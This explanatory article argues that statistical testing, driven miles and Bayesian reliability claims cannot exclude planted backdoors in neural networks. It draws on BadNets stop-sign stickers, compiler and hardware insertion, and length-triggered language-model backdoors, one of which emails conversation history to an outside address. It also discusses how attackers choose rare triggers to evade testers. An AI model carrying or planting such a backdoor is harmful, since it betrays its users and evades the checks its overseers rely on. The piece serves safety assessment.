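# Why testing and verification cannot rule out dormant backdoors in learned components

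## What a dormant backdoor is and how it differs from an ordinary fault

A dormant backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted in a trained model and that has no visible effect until a chosen input pattern appears. Conventional software can contain similar devices, called logic bombs and trapdoors, which do nothing until a certain date or until the program receives a certain string. A careful reviewer might find these by reading the code. A reviewer cannot do the same with a neural network, because the planted behaviour is stored in the same numerical weights as the model's legitimate behaviour.

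Safety engineers face this problem wherever a system contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a car's neural network for recognising traffic signs. Before such a system goes into service, its maker may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of this approach.

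For learned components, most of that evidence comes from tests. Testing means running the component on a finite number of demands and counting the failures. A demand is one occasion on which the component must act correctly, which here means one image to classify. Engineers try to draw the test demands from the operational profile, the probability distribution of demands that the system meets in use, so that the failure rate in the laboratory predicts the failure rate on the road. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that were never tested. Formal verification plays a small part so far. According to the National Academies, existing methods certify robustness only against narrow classes of change to an image, such as alterations below a fixed size, and do not scale to large, deep networks.

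Learned components also lack the written functional specification that an ordinary component has. Instead, they have a set of training examples, which cannot cover every possible input. Engineers therefore have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between known examples gets a response between the known responses. A backdoor is a place where someone has deliberately broken that assumption.

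### The stop sign and the sticker

The standard demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), concerns traffic signs. The paper considers a user who designs a network but cannot supply the weeks of computing needed to train it. The user sends the design and the training data to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they keep back a validation set and accept the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target, a*.

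A malicious trainer must then meet two conditions. The model's accuracy on the validation set must be at least a*, and for every input x with a certain secret property, written P(x) = 1, the model must output a label l(x) that the attacker has chosen and that an honestly trained model would not output. The property P is the trigger in its most general form. It can be a sticker, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also mentions sunglasses and earrings as triggers for facial recognition systems, as well as patterns that run through the whole image.

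Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and an existing detection network, whose structure they did not change. They tried three stickers as triggers, a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They trained one backdoored network for each trigger by adding mislabelled images of stickered signs to the training data. Each network was meant to read signs normally, except that it would classify a stop sign with the right sticker as a speed-limit sign.

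Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that carry no trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants; Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, for instance, compute it as the fraction of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. The attacker wants both to be high. The buyer can measure clean accuracy, but needs the trigger to measure the attack success rate. For the sign recognisers the figures were as follows, in per cent:

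| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 89.7 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The backdoor was well hidden, but not perfectly. The network with the bomb trigger was twelve percentage points less accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs than a network without a backdoor. A user who compared the two class by class might well have asked why, but a user who could train a network without a backdoor would have had little reason to hire the trainer. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in one corner, the error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network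 without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical object can trigger the backdoor without digital editing, but one photograph cannot establish how often a sticker works, at what distances or in what light.

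### Planted faults and ordinary ones

Ordinary faults can be dormant too, so dormancy alone does not distinguish a backdoor. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and calls the input that activates it an activation pattern. Most internal faults alternate between the two states. Most of the faults that remain in large and complex software are also "elusive", the paper's term for faults that depend on intricate combinations of internal state and external requests that rarely occur and are hard to reproduce. A sign recogniser without a backdoor has dormant faults as well. The sticker is mechanically an activation pattern like any other, and the differences begin with where it came from.

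Ordinary faults in a learned component arise unintentionally from its training. The National Academies list among the causes gaps in the training set, labelling mistakes, accidental correlations, and a tendency of learning methods to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears. The snow acted as an accidental trigger, which engineers can look for by changing the backgrounds and checking the system's answers. With a backdoor, a person chooses the trigger deliberately, with some idea of how the buyer will test the component.

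Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model without a backdoor to make mistakes. Someone who wants to fool an ordinary sign recogniser has to use whatever working pattern a search turns up, while someone who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern beforehand and can make it as simple as a yellow square. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if models become immune to adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

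Ordinary failures also tend to occur on difficult inputs. Signs are hard to read from far away or in fog, snow, rain or low light, and a network trained on pictures of stop signs in mild conditions will have trouble with pictures taken in harsh ones. Testers can therefore focus on difficult conditions, and if a component starts to make errors as fog thickens, they have some warning of where it will fail.

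A backdoor need not lie near such a region. Gu and colleagues tested a variant of the attack in which the yellow square was meant to make the network choose any wrong class. The honest network classified 90.0% of signs correctly without the sticker and 82.0% with it, so the sticker makes a sign a little harder to read. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly, a drop that the added difficulty cannot explain. A tester who worked outwards from the hard cases would have no particular reason to try a clean, well-lit stop sign with a yellow square on it. In the case of the real Post-it, the model's confidence did not reveal the backdoor either.

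Statistical testing also assumes that the inputs used in testing come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in use. This assumption often fails without anyone intending it. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there. Engineers call this distribution shift, and it is a serious problem in its own right. But a change in the patient population isn't aimed at the model's weak spots, whereas an attacker deliberately supplies the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

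The yellow-square network misreads 12.2% of clean stop signs and at least 90.3% of those with the trigger sticker. If q is the share of stop signs that carry the sticker, the network's error rate on stop signs is roughly (1 − q) × 12.2% + q × 90.3%. In a test set collected on ordinary roads, q is close to zero. Even if one stop sign in a million had a matching sticker, the backdoor would raise the expected error rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. In use, the attacker controls q, and at a junction where somebody has put the sticker on the stop sign, q is 1 for every car that arrives.

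The same gap appears outside road traffic. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier and checks the result on held-out applications. Such random spot-checks miss behaviour on rare inputs, and a dishonest supplier could sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

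According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Someone has to tamper with the model, and someone has to put the trigger in front of the camera, perhaps years later. For a road sign, the trigger can be a Post-it note. Getting a trigger to a sensor inside a locked plant may be much harder, unless the attacker chose one that will appear there without help.

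### Where a backdoor can enter

Poisoning the training data, as in *BadNets*, is one of several ways to insert a backdoor. According to NIST, an attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, or the learning algorithm's source code, including its random number generator. For certain kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that an attacker can plant by tampering only with the randomness, while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one. Hong and colleagues edited the stored weights of finished models directly, with no training, and reached attack success rates of at least 96% on four datasets. A developer who starts from somebody else's pretrained model inherits any backdoor its supplier left in it. Clifford, Shumailov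 and Zhao (2022), in *ImpNet*, showed that an attacker can also insert a backdoor during compilation, the step that turns a model into code for a particular machine, after all checks on the data and training are over. Conversion between file formats carries a similar risk; *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites disclosures of models on public hubs that acquired hidden branches during export. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a backdoor in hardware, a malicious circuit in a commercial machine-learning accelerator that lies dormant until somebody programs it in the field. The circuit then swaps a few parameters of a traffic-sign recogniser as the chip processes it, leaving the model file and the software unchanged.

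When a laboratory tests a model on its own computers and then compiles it for a vehicle's chip, the test report covers a different object from the one that ships, which makes the report harder to interpret.

### What a passed test would have to establish

Tests do catch some backdoors. If the user in *BadNets* had included a few stop signs with yellow Post-its in the validation set, testing would very probably have revealed that the recogniser misread them. An attacker who picks a trigger that also occurs in everyday images runs that risk. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance is even easier to notice. According to NIST, it usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, because the damage is large and affects ordinary inputs.

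A safety case needs more than the chance that a test will happen to expose a backdoor, though. Tests can provide good evidence that a recogniser misreads fewer than a stated share of the signs in its operational profile, because that is a claim about an average. The claim that the recogniser contains no backdoor covers every condition that somebody might have chosen as a trigger, including conditions that the operational profile hardly ever produces. A passed test supports this claim only to the extent that a backdoored recogniser would have failed the test.

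The question is whether passing tests, of any kind and number, justifies the claim that no backdoor is present. Passing the plain accuracy check in *BadNets* does not. The network with the flower trigger scored 90.2% on clean images, and the network without a backdoor scored 90.0%. A user who required 90.1% would have rejected the network without a backdoor and installed the one with the trigger.

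## Why failure-free tests and driven miles say little about a trigger

A buyer who does not trust a single accuracy score can ask for a longer test. Suppose that the component fails on each demand with some unknown probability p, and that the demands are independent of one another. It will then pass n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A component with a high p is unlikely to get through a long run, so a long run of passes is evidence that p is low. By convention, testers reject every value of p under which the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value is the solution of

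(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the tester can claim a failure probability below about 3 in 1,000, and after a million, below about 3 in a million.

Testers call this "95% confidence". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the phrase means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the test, including how likely they thought it was that somebody had planted a fault.

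### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Each mile counts as a demand, and a failure is a death, an injury or a crash. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its maker would have to drive it about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. The report also gives the mileage for two harder claims and for less severe failures. The years in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

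| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

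Measuring a failure rate takes more driving than bounding it, because the tester has to wait for failures to happen. An estimate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting a lower death rate if the improvement is real. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, that chance would be only 50%.

Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that driving the necessary distance before putting the cars on sale was "an impossible proposition".

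Software engineers had found the same limit in the 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that some failure rates are too low for any practical amount of testing to confirm. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may end up with a target of about one death in ten billion miles, which by the same rule would require 30 billion miles without a death.

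The smaller of these distances are now within reach. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 200 times the distance Google's cars had covered when RAND published its report. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in the first half of July.

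That does not mean Waymo has passed RAND's test, which requires miles without a death. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than forty years to reach the 8.8 billion miles in the second row.

For injuries, though, the record is already strong. Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers on the same streets. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles. Those miles are good evidence of how often these cars hurt people in ordinary traffic. Waymo describes the data as a retrospective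 check and says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its system is ready.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The 3/n rule holds only if demands are independent and the failure probability is constant. For a car, Zhao and colleagues explain, this means that the vehicle must be finished, its environment must stay the same, and what happens in one mile must not affect any other. They accept this as a tolerable approximation in many practical cases, but note that companies normally update their cars as test miles accumulate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, adds that a fatal failure might force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete.

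Updates weaken the evidence from driven miles even more when the concern is a backdoor. If a company retrains its sign recogniser every few months, engineers can argue that the new version probably performs about as well as the old one, since the method and most of the data are the same. That argument doesn't extend to a backdoor, because someone who tampers with the latest training run, or with the compiler that prepares the network for the car, changes a network that has driven no miles. The 271 million miles are spread across many versions of the software, and those driven by earlier versions cannot reveal a backdoor that entered with the latest one.

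The rule also requires test demands to match the operational profile, though for most faults a rough match is enough. If no kind of demand is more than k times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure probability in use is at most k times the probability in the test. For example, a city with twice as much fog will at most double the failures that fog causes. Engineers can allow for this with a safety margin if they know roughly how large k might be.

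### The chance of meeting the trigger

Let q be the probability that a single test demand happens to carry the trigger. A test of n independent demands misses the trigger every time with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

which is close to nq as long as nq is small. This is the calculation behind the 3/n rule with q in place of p, and it has a similar consequence. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, a tester needs about 3/q demands.

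If a trigger turns up by chance in one demand in a billion, a test of 10 million demands has about a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need three billion demands.

Now suppose that the attacker uses a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that an input made without the key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. A trillion tests would have about a 3 in 10^27 chance of finding the trigger. A laboratory that ran a billion billion tests every second would need about 32 trillion years for a 95% chance. More testing might still find the one-in-a-billion trigger, but it is not a practical way to find this one.

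The same formula gives a rough estimate of what Waymo's miles could have revealed, if we generously assume that one unchanged network drove all 271.3 million of them. A trigger that turns up by chance once in every 90 million miles would have had about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For a trigger that turns up once in a billion miles, the chance would have been 24%. A fleet of this size therefore has a good chance of encountering fairly common triggers, which is a reason not to dismiss driven miles altogether.

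A safety case needs more than the chance of encountering the trigger, because a tester can correctly claim a low failure probability for a component that contains a working backdoor. Suppose the 10 million demands produce no failures, so the tester claims a failure probability below 3 in 10 million. Suppose also that the component always fails on the one-in-a-billion trigger and never otherwise. Its true failure probability under test conditions is then one in a billion, 300 times lower than the claimed limit.

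### After release

Once the component is in use, the attacker sets q, as with the stickered stop sign. If they present the trigger in one demand in a thousand, the component fails at least once in a thousand demands, more than 3,000 times the rate the tester claimed. The trigger has gone from one demand in a billion to one in a thousand, so k in the safety margin above is a million. For the 128-bit trigger, k would be about 3 × 10^35. No engineer allows a margin that large.

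Attackers care about the attack success rate, and failure-free tests put almost no limit on it. Ten million demands without a failure show that q, the probability that a demand contains the trigger, multiplied by the attack success rate is probably below 3 in 10 million. If q is one in a billion, the product stays below that bound even when the attack success rate is 100%.

Failures caused by a backdoor are also not independent of each other. Clubic puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 robotaxis. If the cars in such a fleet run the same network, they share any backdoor in it, and an attacker who can place the trigger in many streets could do so on the same morning. An average number of crashes per mile does not distinguish 40 failures spread over ten years from 40 in one hour. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes from cyberattacks among the new risks that self-driving cars may bring, but their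 calculations assume that all failures occur at a steady rate.

The tester's claim remains a fair prediction if nobody presents the trigger. An assessor might argue that no outsider can reach the sensor, but that argument would depend on fences and access controls, and no number of failure-free tests would strengthen it.

### Triggers that turn up by chance

Some triggers are everyday objects that can appear without an attacker present. Wenger and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally-Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched existing datasets for objects that could serve as triggers. Testers are much more likely to encounter a trigger of this kind. If one person in a hundred wears the sunglasses that activate a face recogniser's backdoor, 300 photographs of faces have a 95% chance of including at least one such pair.

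The attacker therefore has to compromise between a trigger that is easy to present when the time comes and one that testers will not meet. Ordinary objects are easy to present, but testers are more likely to meet them. By the formula, an attacker who expects a test of 10 million demands and wants to keep the risk of an encounter below 5% needs a trigger that occurs in fewer than about one demand in 200 million. A particular sticker in a particular place on a sign may well be that rare and still cost almost nothing to make. The attacker can also make a trigger rarer by combining features. Two features that each occur independently in one demand in 100,000 will occur together in one in ten billion.

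The formula does not apply when the trigger is a date. If the date is next year, no test run before then can meet the trigger, however many there are, unless testers think to set the clock forward. The backdoor also needs an input that reveals the date. A language model may well have the date in its instructions, but a network that receives only a cropped picture of a road sign normally has no such input.

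A trigger can also depend on place. Waymo's analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and El Español reports plans to reach Madrid in 2027. If the trigger were an object common in Madrid but absent from those five cities, it could have had no effect on the American record and then appear every day after the expansion, without the attacker doing anything. Local testing before the launch would probably encounter it, which is a good reason for a company not to rely on its American miles as evidence of safety in Spain.

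The most detailed recent measurements come from *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), which describes backdoors in language models triggered by the length of the input rather than by any object or phrase in it. The researchers measured length in tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and tried three kinds of trigger: any length above a threshold, any length within a band, and one exact length. When the models sorted news articles by topic, all three triggers had attack success rates above 96% in four families of models, while accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. One model, for example, went from 91.68% without a backdoor to 91.01% with an exact-length trigger. On a harder test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by about 5.6 percentage points, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

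In choosing among the three, the attacker trades ease of activation against the risk that a tester triggers the backdoor by accident. A threshold is the easiest to reach, since conversations grow longer on their own, and it tolerates small errors in the attacker's guess about how the system formats its inputs. An exact length is harder for a tester to hit by accident, but the attacker must know the formatting precisely and be able to craft the input. It is also more fragile. When the training data included 100 honest examples that happened to have the trigger length, the success rate of the exact-length backdoor fell to about 78%, while the threshold backdoor stayed at about 95%. The models also did not learn sharp boundaries, so lengths close to the chosen one sometimes activated the backdoor, which makes accidental activation more likely than the attacker intended.

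Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that no one has to trigger on purpose. Once a conversation was long enough, the model was supposed to issue a command to email the conversation history to an outside address. When they simulated ordinary conversations, the model issued the command in 1% of the 100 conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of the 46 between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of the 32 longer ones. They regard this as a proof of concept, because actual harm would depend on whether the surrounding software carries out such commands.

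Ordinary testing would work well against this backdoor. If it succeeds in 75% of long conversations, three of them give a 98% chance of seeing at least one leak. Even if it succeeds in only 1% of short conversations, about 300 of them would give a 95% chance, though the 1% figure comes from a single leak and is very uncertain. A test set of brief questions and answers would favor the attacker, but a test drawn from real use, with its long conversations, would probably expose the backdoor within a day. The advice to match the operational profile is sound here because the trigger is part of that profile.

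### Recognising the wrong answer

A tester who meets the trigger discovers the backdoor only if they recognise that the output is wrong. A wrong label on a news article is easier to miss than a command to email a private conversation to a stranger, and a triggered output may even be correct. In the experiment with news topics, a model without a backdoor gave the attacker's chosen label for 25% of the triggered inputs, because about a quarter of the articles belonged to that topic. If d is the probability that a tester who meets the trigger recognises the output as a failure, the chance of discovery falls from 1 − (1 − q)^n to 1 − (1 − qd)^n. For the news sorter, d can be at most about three quarters.

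Even a tester who meets the trigger may not notice the backdoor, because the model also makes ordinary mistakes. Suppose a tester runs 10 million articles through a news sorter whose backdoor is triggered by articles of one exact length, and one article in 3,000 has that length. The tester meets the trigger more than 3,000 times, and about 2,500 of those answers are wrong. But the model also makes about 900,000 ordinary errors, because its clean accuracy is 91%. The backdoor accounts for fewer than 3 errors in every 1,000, and nothing marks them as different. A tester who looked only at the total would see nothing unusual, although one who happened to sort the errors by length would see a spike.

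The problem is worse on the road, where most demands come with no correct answer to check the output against. A laboratory test has a label for each picture, so it records every misread stop sign. RAND's calculations count deaths, injuries and crashes. If a car with a backdoored recogniser meets its trigger at an empty junction, drives through without stopping and hits nothing, the mile counts as a success. If only one misread sign in a hundred leads to a crash, d is 0.01 for anyone who relies on crash statistics, and the fleet needs a hundred times as many miles for the same chance of discovery. Companies that review their recordings for traffic violations can detect many more of these failures, if a person or another program notices the violation. Even then, the engineers have to work out why it happened, and a stop sign misread once, in good light, looks like another ordinary error in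 a component that already makes some.

Wen and colleagues stress that length triggers can be detected. A tester who knows about them can write several versions of the same request, differing only in length, and look for abrupt changes in behaviour. Such a test deliberately departs from the operational profile to make the suspected trigger common, so a few hundred demands can reveal what billions of random ones might miss. Wrong answers are also easier to spot, because the tester knows that the answers ought to agree. But the tester must first suspect length, or have it in a catalogue of scenarios to try. A thousand tests with stickers on stop signs raise q only for stickers of that kind, not for triggers that nobody thought to include.

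## Bayesian reliability claims when a planted fault cannot be excluded

An assessor who cannot wait for hundreds of millions of failure-free miles usually has some evidence about the system before the test starts. Engineers have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps verified a simple monitor that stops the car when the main software goes wrong. The 3/n rule does not use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can. The assessor judges how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior distribution), then uses the test results to update those probabilities (the posterior distribution). Unlike the classical "95% confidence", the result is a probability that the failure rate is below the required bound.

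The prior is hard to justify because a complete distribution assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone has grounds for so much detail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people tend to judge probabilities well only where they predict often and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Assessors therefore often pick a mathematically convenient distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn that after a test with no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice.

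### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a target. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The assessor finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence and reports that figure.

Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem that does this for self-driving cars. It uses the following symbols:

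- X is the car's unknown probability of a fatal accident per mile.
- n is the number of miles driven, and k is the number of fatal accidents in them.
- p is the bound that the assessor wants to claim for X.
- ε is the engineering goal, a stricter rate that the developers aimed for.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before the road test, that X is at or below ε.
- p_l is the lowest rate that current technology allows. It might be 10^-15, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

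Theorem 1 states that the lowest posterior confidence in X ≤ p is

θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) / [θ x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) + (1 − θ) x₃^k (1 − x₃)^(n−k)]

if p is greater than ε, and zero otherwise. The least favourable prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. One is x₁, which lies between p_l and ε and has probability θ. The other is x₃, which lies above ε and has probability 1 − θ. Their exact values depend on p_l, ε, p, n and k.

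With no accidents (k = 0), x₁ equals ε and x₃ equals p. This means the most sceptical assessor believes that a good car only just meets its goal and a bad car only just misses the required bound, which makes the two as hard to tell apart by driving as the stated beliefs allow.

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as p and a rate 100 times lower as the goal ε. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, compared with 275 million by the classical method. In effect, those miles raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million miles. The same formula gives about 273 million for even prior odds, close to the classical figure.

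Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the test driving needed, but no amount of driving will support a bound below ε, because the assessor claimed no knowledge of rates that low. The reduction also depends on θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the verification of simple safety monitors and the record of similar systems. If that evidence depends on the supplier being honest, the 90% value of θ does too.

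### Claims that a component has no faults

Assessors can also use prior evidence to argue that a component probably has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that all were correct, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. An assessor might reasonably believe that it was "perfect", which Littlewood and Rushby define as never suffering a critical failure however long it operates.

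Since nobody can be certain that the second channel is perfect, they assign a probability to its perfection. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both do. If the first channel fails on a random demand with probability 1 in 1,000 and the second has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a random demand is at most 1 in 100,000. As evidence for perfection, they list a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and a clean test record.

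A claim that a component is probably fault-free is especially useful over long periods. If the component is fault-free with probability P, its chance of surviving any number of future demands is at least P, whatever the operational profile. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. For 90% confidence that it will never fail, an assessor could show either that its failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per demand or that it is fault-free with probability 90%.

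A learned component is a poor candidate for a claim of perfection. The backdoor-free sign recogniser in *BadNets* misread a tenth of the signs. Once failures have occurred, worst-case confidence in a long failure-free future falls towards zero, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). An assessor might instead make the narrower claim that the component has no backdoor. Ordinary errors would not refute that claim, provided that someone could tell them from errors caused by a trigger.

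### Confidence that grows with the fleet

Companies often start with a few vehicles and add more as safe miles accumulate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalize this practice mathematically by calculating a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of a mishap reaches an agreed limit. Each safe period extends the horizon, and the company can slow the growth of its fleet to stay within it.

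The calculation builds on Strigini and Povyakalo's result. Suppose that the system is fault-free with probability P and otherwise fails on each demand with probability x. After t safe demands, its chance of surviving s more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − x)^(t+s)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − x)^t]

The assessor does not need to know x, the failure rate of a faulty system, and can instead use the value that gives the lowest chance of getting through the next period without failure. That value is neither very large nor very small, because a faulty system with a large x would already have failed, and one with a tiny x will probably survive the next period too. If the probability P that the system has no fault is 0.9 and the fleet has driven for a year without failure, the worst-case chance of another year without failure is about 97%. If the fleet grows and drives ten times as far in the second year, that chance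 is about 93%.

This is a sensible way to introduce a system whose faults are accidental. The claim is much weaker than a failure rate of one in a billion, but it covers a definite period and the company can keep renewing it. But Bishop and colleagues assume that the probability of a mishap is the same on every demand, past and future.

### Adding a planted fault

Now suppose that an assessor gives probability r to the possibility that somebody has planted a backdoor in a sign recogniser. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the backdoored version behaves exactly like a clean one except on triggered inputs, where it always fails and the testers always notice. With q again the chance that a test demand carries the trigger, a backdoored recogniser passes n demands with probability (1 − q)^n, and Bayes' theorem gives

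odds of a backdoor after n passes = r/(1 − r) × (1 − q)^n

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define a program's "testability" as the probability that it fails a test, given that it contains a fault. Here the testability is q. Strigini and Povyakalo note that assessors usually cannot establish a lower limit on q even for accidental faults. An attacker who plants a backdoor has a reason to make q as small as possible.

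The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any published assessment. Suppose r is 1 in 1,000 and, once the recogniser is in service, an attacker presents the trigger on 1 demand in 10,000. The table shows what a million passes would achieve at different trigger frequencies in the test.

| Chance that a test demand carries the trigger | Probability of a backdoor after a million passes | Probability of a backdoor failure per demand in use |
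|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as in use | 4 × 10^-47 | 4 × 10^-51 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 2,700 | 3.7 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,001 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 1 in 2^128 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |

The last column is the probability that the component is faulty times the probability that it fails if it is faulty. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the same product for ordinary software, where it holds because a fault-free program never fails.

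In the bottom row, the failure probability is still 10^-7 after a trillion passes. That is 100 times a target of 10^-9 per demand, even if the recogniser never makes an ordinary mistake. To meet the target, the assessor would have to justify an r of at most 1 in 100,000, or show that an attacker could present the trigger far less often.

The figure of 10^-7 is an average over two situations. The recogniser has a 999 in 1,000 chance of having no backdoor and never failing in this way, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing once in every 10,000 demands. If the backdoor is present, a fleet that reads a million signs a day would misread 100 of them every day because of the attack. Strigini and Povyakalo discuss a similar case in aviation. Ninety per cent confidence that software has no catastrophic faults might satisfy a rule that such failures should not be expected in the lifetime of an aircraft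 type. But if the remaining 10% could mean a failure on one flight in a hundred, people would probably still find the risk unacceptable.

The recogniser has at least a 99.9% chance of never suffering a backdoor failure in its lifetime, but its failure rate per demand is a hundred times the target. The buyer needs both figures from the assessor.

### When test and use have different failure rates

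The top row of the table shows that the Bayesian arithmetic works well when the trigger is as common in the test as in use. A million passes would then practically rule the backdoor out. Theorem 1 depends on this match because it uses the same X for the miles already driven and the miles to come. With a backdoor, X stays close to the ordinary failure rate until the attacker acts, then rises.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem for changing conditions, such as a move to a new city. The assessor states a confidence φ that the car's failure rate will be no worse in the second city than in the first. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. To support that claim in the second city, the car needs no further miles if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8.

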